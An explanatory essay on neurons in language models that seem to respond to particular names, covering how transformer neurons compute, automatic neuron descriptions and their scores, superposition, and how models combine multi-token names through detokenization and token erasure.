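# Neurons that respond to particular names in language models, and whether they help predict names

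## What is a neuron in a language model, and what could it mean for one to detect a name?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Neurons are the individual units of the feed-forward blocks. GPT2-medium, a small model by today's standards, has 98,304 of them (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*).

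Some neurons respond more strongly to one name, such as "Obama" or "Paris", than to anything else researchers have tried. The term *name neuron* is useful for these because it doesn't specify why the neuron responds. The neuron could be responding to the spelling, to the person or place it names, or to contexts where the name is about to come next. A list of sentences that activate the neuron is often consistent with all three explanations. Whether the activity helps the model produce the name is a separate question. Both questions depend on what a neuron computes, which is fairly simple arithmetic.

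### Tokens, and how names break into them

A model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Tokenizers keep some names whole and split others. They usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so the same name can be tokenized differently depending on where it appears. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, " Ralph" with a leading space, as in the middle of a sentence, is one token, while "Ralph" without the space, as after an opening quotation mark, is two, "R" and "alph". The split can also depend on the tokenizer. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that "Nancy" is one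 token for BERT, an older Google model, and two, "N" and "ancy", for GPT-2, though they don't discuss the leading space, which may well explain the GPT-2 split. They also ran 5,748 first names from US voter files through BERT's tokenizer and found that White names and male names were more likely to be single tokens, in line with earlier work that tied this to how often names occur in training text. Because a name may be one token or several, anyone looking for a neuron that detects it has to choose which token to examine.

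### The residual stream

A language model keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. In Llama 2-7B, the main model in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), it has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Because layers only add to the vector, a later layer can remove an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its opposite.

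Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current stream. Information about a later token therefore cannot reach an earlier position.

A feed-forward block, by contrast, works on one position at a time. A neuron at the token " Obama" takes input only from the stream at that position, though attention may already have added the information that the previous token was " Barack". Researchers who look for name neurons tend to measure at the last token of the name, as Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) do in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, because no earlier position has access to the whole name. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) provides some direct support for this choice. It split ordinary single-token words into pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts")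 and found that the stream at the final piece came to resemble the stream for the intact word. The resemblance faded in later layers, possibly because the stream had begun to carry the prediction of the next token. If so, the same position holds information first about the input and then about the predicted next token, and a neuron there could be responding to either.

### What a neuron computes

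A plain neuron, of the kind in GPT-2, has a read vector $w_{\text{in}}$, a bias $b$ and a write vector $w_{\text{out}}$. Call the stream at some position $x$ (after a normalization step that rescales it). The neuron's activation $a$, and what it does to the stream, are

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{stream} \leftarrow \text{stream} + a\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

The dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is large when the stream points roughly in the direction of the read vector, and that is all we mean when we say a neuron detects something. In GPT-2, the function $\sigma$ is GELU, which leaves large positive inputs nearly unchanged and maps negative ones to values near zero, never below about −0.17. A plain neuron's activation is therefore either clearly positive or close to zero.

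A neuron's write vector is fixed once training ends, and the text affects only how much of that vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron that is active for both Barack Obama and the Japanese town of Obama therefore adds the same direction in both cases. Any difference between the two has to come from how strongly the neuron is active or from other neurons.

Most recent models use a gated neuron instead, commonly the SwiGLU type. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. A gated neuron has two read vectors, and its activation is a product:

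$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Swish has a similar shape to GELU. But the second factor, $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, isn't passed through an activation function, so it can be any negative number. Suppose the gate score is 4 and the input score is −3. Swish(4) is about 3.9, so the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts a large multiple of its write vector from the stream. A plain GELU neuron with an input of −3 would have an activation of about −0.004.

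Anyone who looks for name neurons by collecting the texts with the highest activations may miss half of a gated neuron's behaviour, which may appear only in the texts with the most negative activations. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the model OLMo-7B whose negative activations promote the word "when". They also point out that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so a positive activation has no special meaning in itself. For many of the neurons they examined closely, activations of one sign reached much larger magnitudes than those of the other, and the sign with the larger magnitudes was often easier to interpret.

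A single neuron isn't obviously the right thing to study. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives one argument for doing so. Without the function $\sigma$, one could rotate the whole set of activations, undo the rotation in the write vectors and get the same output, so no individual neuron would be special. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, the rotation no longer cancels, and there is some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with single neurons. This is only a tendency. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a neuron whose strongest known response is to "Paris" may have other functions.

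### From activation to prediction

After the last layer the model compares the stream at each position with one learned vector per vocabulary token. The result of each comparison, a dot product, is that token's logit: its score as the next token, before a final function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum of everything the blocks have added, each logit is a sum too, and one can read off the share that a single neuron contributed. Ferrando and colleagues give it as the activation times the match between the neuron's write vector and the token's vector $u$:

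$$\text{direct effect on " Obama"} = a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_{\text{Obama}}).$$

With made-up numbers, an activation of 10 and a match of 0.05 add 0.5 to the logit of " Obama". That multiplies its odds against any token the neuron leaves alone by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. (The formula treats the last normalization step as a constant rescaling, which is an approximation.)

A neuron's direct effect is its influence on the logits through its own write vector. Its indirect effect comes from neurons and attention heads in later layers, which read what it wrote and behave differently as a result. The two effects can differ greatly. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studied a four-layer model in which later components erased directions that earlier ones had written. It showed that direct effects can then mislead, because the calculation assumes that what a component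 writes is still there at the end. The further a neuron is from the final layer, the more layers could erase what it writes.

### Three kinds of neuron on one piece of text

The next token after this text is very likely " Obama": *The town of Obama in Japan cheered for Barack Obama. Years later the 44th president sent a card signed Barack*. This example assumes that " Obama" and " Barack" are single tokens.

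A token detector responds to a particular token or token sequence, whoever or whatever it refers to. An entity detector responds to a particular person, place or thing across different spellings and descriptions. Yona and colleagues look for such neurons, which they call *entity cells*. A continuation neuron is active when a particular token is likely to come next, and raises or lowers that token's logit. Idealized neurons of each type, all tied to "Obama", would behave as follows.

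| Position in the text | Token detector for " Obama" | Entity detector for Barack Obama | Continuation neuron for " Obama" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The town of **Obama**" | active | silent | silent |
| "cheered for **Barack**" | silent | perhaps active already | active |
| "cheered for Barack **Obama**" | active | active | silent |
| "the 44th **president**" | silent | active | silent |
| "a card signed **Barack**" | silent | perhaps active | active |

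Few documents mention the Japanese town, so in real text a token detector and an entity detector for "Obama" would be active in mostly the same places. A neuron that is active on " Barack" might be a token detector for " Barack" or a continuation neuron for " Obama", and in ordinary text it is hard to tell which, because "Obama" so often follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues use this pair as their example of a word-pair statistic that a model can store in its embeddings alone, with no layers involved.

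Continuation neurons exist for common words. Gurnee and colleagues found a large family of them in the later layers of GPT-2 models. Some promote a coherent set of tokens, and others suppress one. For example, one neuron suppresses years by lowering the probability of every whole number between 1700 and 2050. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "well". Its strongest activation in their sample is on the word "Oh", in a passage that continues "Oh, well", so someone who looked only at that token would think the neuron detects "Oh".

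### How detecting a name could help to predict one

The model uses the stream at each position to predict the next token, so a neuron active at a name's last token can directly change only the prediction of what follows the name. It cannot change the prediction of the name itself, because the model made that prediction earlier in the text, and computation at later positions cannot affect earlier ones.

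If a neuron is active on " Obama" and its write vector matches the vector for " Obama", its direct effect is to make "Obama Obama" more likely. That is rarely useful, which is a problem for the intuitive picture of an "Obama neuron" that helps the model say "Obama". It makes more sense for a neuron that detects a token to make that token less likely to come next. Gerstner and Schütze cite work by Voita and colleagues on the OPT models, in which some early-layer neurons detect a specific token and then suppress it. There are still four ways in which a name neuron's activity might help to predict a name.

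A neuron can help complete a name already begun. In *The crowd cheered for Barack*, a neuron active on " Barack" can directly raise the logit of " Obama", because the surname comes next. Similarly, when a name is split into pieces, a neuron active on "R" can raise the logit of "alph". In these cases the neuron detects the beginning of the name, so a measurement at the name's last token would miss it.

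A neuron that detects a name can help the model recall a related name. For example, the next token after *The wife of Barack Obama is named* should be " Michelle". The neuron is active at " Obama", but the model makes the prediction two tokens later, at " named". Attention has to carry the neuron's contribution to that position, probably after other layers have processed it, so the effect is indirect. An entity detector would suit this job better than a token detector, because " Obama" can also refer to a town.

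A neuron that detects a name can leave information that attention later uses to repeat the name. In *They waited for Ralph, and nobody spoke until*, a good guess for the next token is " Ralph", and an attention head at " until" could fetch it from the earlier position. A neuron active at that earlier position might make the name easier to find or copy, but it might also be unnecessary. Elhage and colleagues observed attention heads copying names in models that had no feed-forward blocks, and so no neurons in the sense used here. These included two-layer models with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

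A neuron can also be active just before the name appears. In *The 44th president of the United States was*, a continuation neuron active on " was" can raise the logit of " Barack" directly, although no part of the name has occurred yet. "Detection" is a slightly odd word for this, since the neuron responds to a prediction that earlier layers have started to form. This case is also hard to separate from the completion of a name, because a neuron active on " Barack" may be responding to the first name or to the growing likelihood of the surname. A phrase like *Michelle and Barack* would help to distinguish the two, since the surname is much less likely to follow it.

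## Which neurons are known to respond to particular names?

Very few neurons are known, on good evidence, to respond to particular names. The strongest cases are the entity cells of Yona and colleagues, which include cells for Obama and Paris. Almost all the others come from projects in which one language model writes short descriptions of another's neurons, because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many to examine by hand. These descriptions are useful for finding candidates, but they are much weaker evidence that a neuron responds to one name and not to similar ones.

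### OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from texts that activate it, then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of some text. The description's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and a value near 0 means the description is useless for prediction.

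OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting". A neuron for a single surname would probably fall into that group, so the 1,000 may include name neurons, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any. In their contributor credits, Bills and colleagues single out other kinds of neurons, such as neurons for similes and a "don't stop" neuron.

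The team noticed that GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad, so searching them for a particular name could miss neurons that respond to it. For example, a neuron that responds to one senator's name might be described as "names of politicians".

The descriptions also cover only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Its description would be the same whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps count sentences. Similarly, a neuron described as "activates on the name Obama" could make " Obama" either more or less likely to come next.

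### Llama-3.1-8B and the town of Rolla

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research lab, later did the same for a newer model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* covers all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Llama's neurons are gated, so each got two descriptions, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. The researchers gave an explainer model 10 to 20 excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted, and it generated a description. They repeated this 25 times with varying excerpts and added the highest-scoring description to their database. The process cost about five cents per neuron.

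The score here is a Pearson correlation. Let $a_i$ be the neuron's real activation at token $i$, and $\hat a_i$ the activation that a second model, the simulator, predicts from the description. With bars for averages,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}.$$

The sums run over every token in 25 excerpts, 20 where the neuron's activation peaks highest and five chosen at random. On a test set of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55. OpenAI's GPT-2 descriptions had averaged 0.151, but the two projects differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough. The scores also depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues had trained theirs on descriptions much like the ones it scored. With a general-purpose model instead, the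 average was 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

One of their examples shows how easily a description can confuse spelling and meaning. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, a candidate description about stability, reliability and quality scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Someone who saw a few excerpts containing "stable" could easily have chosen the first description. The same could happen with a name, if a neuron responds to a string of letters but its top excerpts are mostly about one person.

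Some neurons in this model respond to places. Choi and colleagues show one that activates most negatively on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and Kent, Washington, and most positively on passages that mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast. It seems to respond to a region, or to the contrast between two regions, rather than to any one place name.

The best-documented candidate for a single name is neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) include it in a comparison in *NeuronScope*, which presents a method meant to describe all of a neuron's meanings. GPT-4o writes several rough descriptions of a neuron and splits them into single conditions ("activates when..."), and a clustering program groups similar conditions. GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds, with eight new candidates in each round, and keeps the one that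 scores best.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also described the neuron with the approach of Choi and colleagues. That description is about the names of specific US cities, and it lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. NeuronScope produced three statements instead:

- The neuron is most active on the token "Rolla", in any context.
- It activates on towns known for a particular institution, event or characteristic.
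- It activates on the name of any populated place in the world, in any language or script.

The simplest reading is that the neuron responds to town names in general, more strongly to American college towns, and most strongly to Rolla. The statements are nested, since Rolla is a town known for an institution (a technical university), and any such town is a populated place. All eight places in the other description are college towns too. The neuron may still be a "Rolla neuron" in the loose sense of a name neuron, since "Rolla" gives its strongest known response.

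The way Liu and colleagues chose their neurons is also evidence against a neuron dedicated to Rolla. In each layer, they studied the 200 neurons that were active most often across their texts. Neuron 12085 was probably one of these, and if so, it is active far too often to respond only to Rolla, a Missouri town of about 20,000 people.

The statements about neuron 12085 have also had little checking. Descriptions of Llama neurons in this layer averaged a score of 0.51 after the rewriting, up from 0.45, but the comparison gives no separate scores for the statements about this neuron. It also doesn't cover the neuron's negative activations, which could respond to something else. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious test of giving the model text about a person called Rolla, or the names of a few hundred towns without universities.

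Another neuron in the same layer, number 10873, may respond to brand names or to words that are run together. The description made with Choi and colleagues' approach calls it a detector of brand names and gives "homedepot", "americanstandard", "RealEstate" and "NewYork" as examples. All four are two words run together, but "RealEstate" and "NewYork" aren't really brands. NeuronScope's description puts more weight on the run-together form, and mentions compound words and the run-together style that programmers use. The two possibilities could be tested with "Sony", which should activate a neuron that detects brands, and "blueberrypie", which should activate one that detects run-together words.

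### Unscored candidates in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each neuron, where visitors can ask a language model to describe the neuron. Two pages for GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, show that a description without a score can mean little.

Neuronpedia describes neuron 29 in layer 2 as responding to parts of surnames with the pattern "McN" and to small words such as "and", "said" and "as", but the page has no score or example activations. The neuron may respond to two unrelated things, or the two may be related. A surname in a news story is often followed by "said", and attention could have carried information about the surname to that next token, so the neuron might be responding to the same information at both positions. Either way, "McN" would cover McNamara, McNeil and McNally, so the neuron would detect a spelling pattern rather than a particular name.

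Neuron 0 in layer 0 has two descriptions on Neuronpedia, again without scores or activations. According to GPT-4 Turbo's description, the neuron responds to words for personal names or locations. According to GPT-5's, it responds to a specific but unnamed NBA player and to sequences of repeated numerals. Only GPT-5's description suggests that the neuron responds to a particular name. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a basketball player's name is a personal name and the numerals might come from tables of statistics, but both could also be wrong.

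There are now many more such pages to search. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. A collection that large presumably includes descriptions that mention "Obama" or "Paris", but each would still need the kind of checking that the two GPT-2 pages lack.

### "John" and "Brian" are features, not neurons

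Two of the clearest results for a first name on the site are sparse autoencoder features, not neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each vector as a sum of just a few of them. A feature can combine the output of many neurons, or exist before any neuron has acted.

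The "John" feature is an extreme case. It comes from GPT-2 small's residual stream before the first layer, where the stream holds only the token's embedding and information about its position. The model has no context yet, so the feature can only detect tokens and cannot distinguish one John from another. Neuronpedia gives the feature's density as 0.027%, or about 850 of the 3.1 million tokens on its dashboard.

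The feature's direction also matches the output vectors for several spellings of the name, with " John" at 3.13, "John" at 2.76 and " JOHN" at 2.23. The nearest other name, " George", is at 1.61. This is weak evidence that the feature helps to predict "John", because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score the next token. A direction learned from the embedding of " John" will therefore match the output vector for " John" almost automatically.

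The "Brian" feature comes from the stream just before layer 2 (counting from 0), after two layers of attention and neurons. It's rarer, with a density of 0.007%, and matches output tokens much less specifically. The best match on Neuronpedia's list is " Patrick" at 0.85, while " Brian" is eighth at 0.78, behind tokens including " Matthews", " Terry" and " Reed". So although two automatic descriptions associate the feature with "Brian", its direct effect hardly favours "Brian" over other names. We can't tell from either feature whether GPT-2 small has a neuron for John or for Brian.

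### How top examples overstate selectivity

Most of these descriptions start from the texts where a neuron is most active. If the top twenty texts all contain the name "Rolla", then "Rolla" produces very high activations, but other words may also activate the neuron.

Precision and recall make the difference measurable. First choose a threshold, and call the neuron active wherever its activation is above it. Then

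$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active positions that are the name}}{\text{all active positions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active positions that are the name}}{\text{all positions of the name}}.$$

Suppose a name occurs 50 times in a million tokens, slightly less often than the "Brian" feature is active. A hypothetical neuron could behave as follows.

| Threshold | Active positions | Of which the name | Precision | Recall |
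|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 40% |

At the lowest threshold, more than three quarters of the positions where the neuron is active are something other than the name, although its 20 strongest activations all occur on the name.

Choi and colleagues' score includes five random excerpts to catch descriptions that are too broad, but these would rarely catch this problem. Each excerpt has about 65 tokens after a fixed opening, so the five have about 325 in total. The hypothetical neuron is active on other text at 155 positions per million, so about 19 times out of 20 the excerpts would contain no such position. The description "this one name" could therefore score close to 1 for a neuron with a precision of 22.5%.

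Weak activations can matter because there can be a lot of them. Say the neuron's activation averages 8 on the name and 2.5 on everything else. Its activations then add up to 360 on the name and about 388 on other text, so more than half of what the neuron adds to the residual stream comes from other text. Choi and colleagues had a version of this problem, because some of the model behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations below the top range, which their descriptions might not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it.

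The activations that a list of top examples leaves out might also follow a pattern. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post about an activation function that Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to read, discusses the possibility that features fall into two tiers. Features that line up with a neuron would dominate its activations whenever they are present, and features that don't line up would have a large effect only when the others are absent. A list of top examples would then show the first tier and hide the second. The hypothesis concerns models with that activation function and may not carry over to GPT-2 or Llama.

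Both measures also depend on what counts as the name. Responding to the Japanese town of Obama is correct for a token detector but an error for an entity detector, which should also respond to "the 44th president". The other text in the sample matters just as much. A neuron for towns in general would look very precise for "Rolla" if the other text were cooking recipes, which rarely mention towns. A fair test would include plenty of text about other towns, such as Corvallis and Pullman. There don't seem to be published precision and recall figures for any of the neurons above.

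### Does a typical neuron have one meaning?

A name neuron is more likely to respond to other things if polysemantic neurons are common, but researchers disagree about how common they are. For years the main explanation of polysemanticity was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions, with each feature represented as a direction.

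A toy example shows how this could work for names. Suppose a model represents three names with two neurons, A and B. "Paris" sets the activations (A, B) to (1, 0), "Rolla" to (0, 1), and "Obama" to (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron responds to two unrelated names, so both are polysemantic. A later layer can still tell the names apart, recognising "Obama" when A + B is above 1.2, "Paris" when A − B is above 0.5, and "Rolla" when B − A is above 0.5. This fails only if "Paris" and "Rolla" are both present at one position, because (1, 1) also passes the test for "Obama".

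Names seem well suited to sharing neurons. Each name is rare, and a model seldom has to represent two at the same position, so sharing causes few problems. A model that recognises more names than it has neurons also can't give each name its own neuron.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If "Paris" were (0.9, 0.4) and "Rolla" were (0.4, 0.9), both neurons would respond to both names, but the model would be representing two features in two dimensions, along directions that don't line up with the neurons.

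In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on OpenAI's 2023 neuron descriptions and is now at the startup Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence that neurons mix jobs arbitrarily. In his essay "Neural Networks are Already Clean", quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A pole is apparently either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

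He also went back to GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the weak point is the standard for "one main meaning". Even the 1.7% must come from a looser standard than a score of 0.8, since it amounts to about 5,200 neurons and OpenAI reported only a little over 1,000 at that level. thezvi similarly says that the headline comparison, 1.7% to 90%, is not like for like.

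Cammarata says a neuron starts with one concept and picks up related ones during training. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped contours. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. He also describes a neuron in a language model that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

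Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete explanation of a neuron, even when part of its behaviour makes sense. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and when the essay came out, its technical companion paper had not yet been published.

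Even if the 90% figure is correct, we can't infer much from it about how many neurons are specific to one name. Neuron 12085 could easily be classed as a neuron that responds mainly to towns, and most strongly to Rolla. It would then count as clean by Cammarata's standard but still have low precision for "Rolla". Nanda's worry also applies, because a list of top examples might leave out how the neuron behaves on ordinary town names.

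The "diy" neuron also suggests that token detectors and entity detectors may overlap. If Cammarata is right, it responds both to a string of letters and to a phrase with the same meaning but a different spelling. A neuron for the token " Obama" might similarly come to respond to "the 44th president" during training. It would then respond to different descriptions of the person and, quite possibly, still respond to the name of the Japanese town of Obama.

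## How does a model recognise a name that spans several tokens?

Full names usually take at least two tokens, and no single token is enough to identify the person. "Michael" is a common first name, and "Jordan" is also a country. A model has to combine the two to use what it learned in training about Michael Jordan, the basketball player. It can first do this at " Jordan", because information only moves forwards through the text.

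Researchers call this process *detokenization*. For "Michael Jordan" it seems to go roughly like this:

1. The stream at " Jordan" starts with only that token's embedding.
2. In the first few layers, attention heads at " Jordan" copy in information about " Michael".
3. Feed-forward layers respond to the combination and write vectors that they wouldn't write for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan".
4. About a fifth of the way through the model, the stream at " Jordan" represents the whole name, and later layers can read facts about the player from it.

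A neuron for one full name would most naturally act in the third step, and the entity cells that Yona and colleagues describe are indeed in early layers. But the third step doesn't require such a neuron, because many neurons could recognise a name together even if none is specific to it.

### What attention and the neurons each contribute

The newest evidence for the second and third steps comes from ordinary words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially. It then measured how close the stream at the split word's last token, near the end of the model, came to the stream for the intact word. The measure was cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Some splits came much closer to the intact word than others. "po" + "or" reached 0.91 for "poor", but "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 for "error".

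Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first token. Only attention can bring information about that token to the last position. The researchers took the attention output at "or" in the "poor" run, in layer 1 of Llama 2-7B (the second layer, counting from 0), and inserted it at the same place in the "error" run. This moved the stream towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful one.

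Pairs of words with the same first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", gave the opposite result. Swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while swapping the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention supplies a signal about the first token, and the neurons combine it with the second token.

When this fails, the model can treat the last token as the start of a new word. After "advance" + "d", Llama 2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". A name could presumably fail this way too, and a neuron that detects the whole name would then not activate even though the name is in the text.

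Longer words need a few more layers. The process was 80% complete by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words, with the tokens in between relaying information. The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, but the process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, like Llama, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each position, like GPT-2. A search for full-name neurons should therefore probably go deeper in GPT-2 than in Llama. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues had found signs of the same process in GPT-2's first-layer attention weights, without running any text through the model (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025).

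None of these experiments tests names directly. The method needs a single-token version of the word as its target, so it can't cover names that the tokenizer always splits. The twelve models are also fairly small, with residual streams at most 4,096 dimensions wide, and there don't seem to be similar tests on today's largest models.

### What the last token comes to represent

In 2024, *From Tokens to Words* tested words that the tokenizer always splits. The researchers ran Llama 2-7B on a multi-token word and took the vector from the residual stream at the word's last token. In a separate run, they put that vector in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. The researchers concluded that the model has an *inner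 lexicon*, a set of words it can represent as single units even though its tokenizer splits them. The lexicon has gaps, since for 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector led the model to write the word correctly.

The lexicon also doesn't seem to just record which tokens often occur together. A simple classifier separated real words from shuffled ones with 89% accuracy using the stream at the last token, but with only 61% accuracy using the second-to-last token, although those tokens also often occur together.

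In one of the experiments, which comes close to testing name recognition, the researchers split country names in two and asked Llama 2-7B for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly. When they cancelled the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of random outputs lowered it only to 74%, so the feed-forward layers matter for recognising a split country name, beyond the general damage from removing outputs. But each output is a sum over thousands of neurons, and the experiment can't show whether a few of them or most of them were responsible.

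Researchers also disagree about what the feed-forward layers do here. *From Tokens to Words* describes them as retrieving a stored word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* argues against a discrete lookup, because the result rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the output of layer 1's feed-forward block was scaled from zero to its normal strength. That argument seems weak, because the scaling happens after the neurons have acted, so even a neuron that worked like an on-off switch would give a smooth curve unless a later layer had a sharp threshold.

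### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to the original tokens after a model combines them. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's identity from the stream at its own position or a nearby one. For "Star Wars", one probe would predict " Star" from the stream at " Wars", and another would predict " Wars" from that same position.

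The test used 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2-7B completes correctly. At the last token of the subject's name, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers at identifying both that token and the ones before it. Other tokens showed no such drop. The same pattern appeared for named entities in Wikipedia, for ordinary multi-token words, and in Llama-3-8B. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it, so the loss seems to occur when a multi-token unit is completed.

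Llama 2-7B can write out many multi-token words from a single vector taken from layers 5 to 7, so the vector must still contain enough information to recover their spelling. "Erasure" is therefore probably too strong a word, though the information has become harder to read with a linear probe.

That still matters for name neurons, because a neuron's read vector is also a linear readout. If a probe can no longer find " Wars" in the stream, a neuron in that layer probably can't easily detect the token either. Neurons that detect the last token of a familiar name should therefore be mostly in the earliest layers. A neuron that responds to the name in a later layer is more likely to be reading the combined representation. This is only a tendency, because the probes had to choose among the whole vocabulary, while a neuron might need to pick out just one token.

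Feucht and colleagues also turned the effect into a score for finding the units a model treats as single items. At each position in a sequence of $n$ tokens, probes try to recover the two preceding tokens, and the score uses the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability they give to the right answer. Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the sum of these drops for tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{before}}$ the sum for tokens that come before it. Let $D_{\text{last}}$ be the drop when a probe tries to recover the sequence's last token from its own position. Then

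$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}.$$

Dividing by $2n+1$, the number of drops counted, makes scores comparable between long and short sequences. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens become hard to read but the tokens before it don't.

High-scoring sequences include "North Dakota" in Llama 2-7B and the fighter's name "Chuck Liddell" in Llama-3-8B. But on 500 Wikipedia articles, the score recovered under 2% of the multi-token words and entities, and for Llama-3-8B only 5% of the sequences it found were words or entities. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model fails to recognise a name. The factual prompts also covered only subjects the model knew something about, so they didn't test how it handles the names of obscure people.

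### How neurons can share the work

The clearest early evidence about individual neurons comes from compound words, which pose the same problem as names. "Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" separately, just as "Michael Jordan" refers to someone whom neither token identifies alone. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied 21 such compounds in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), using Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons, chosen for how well their activations predict the compound.

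For each compound, many neurons were active on the full phrase but not when either word appeared with a different partner. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone looking only at its top examples would have missed the other phrases.

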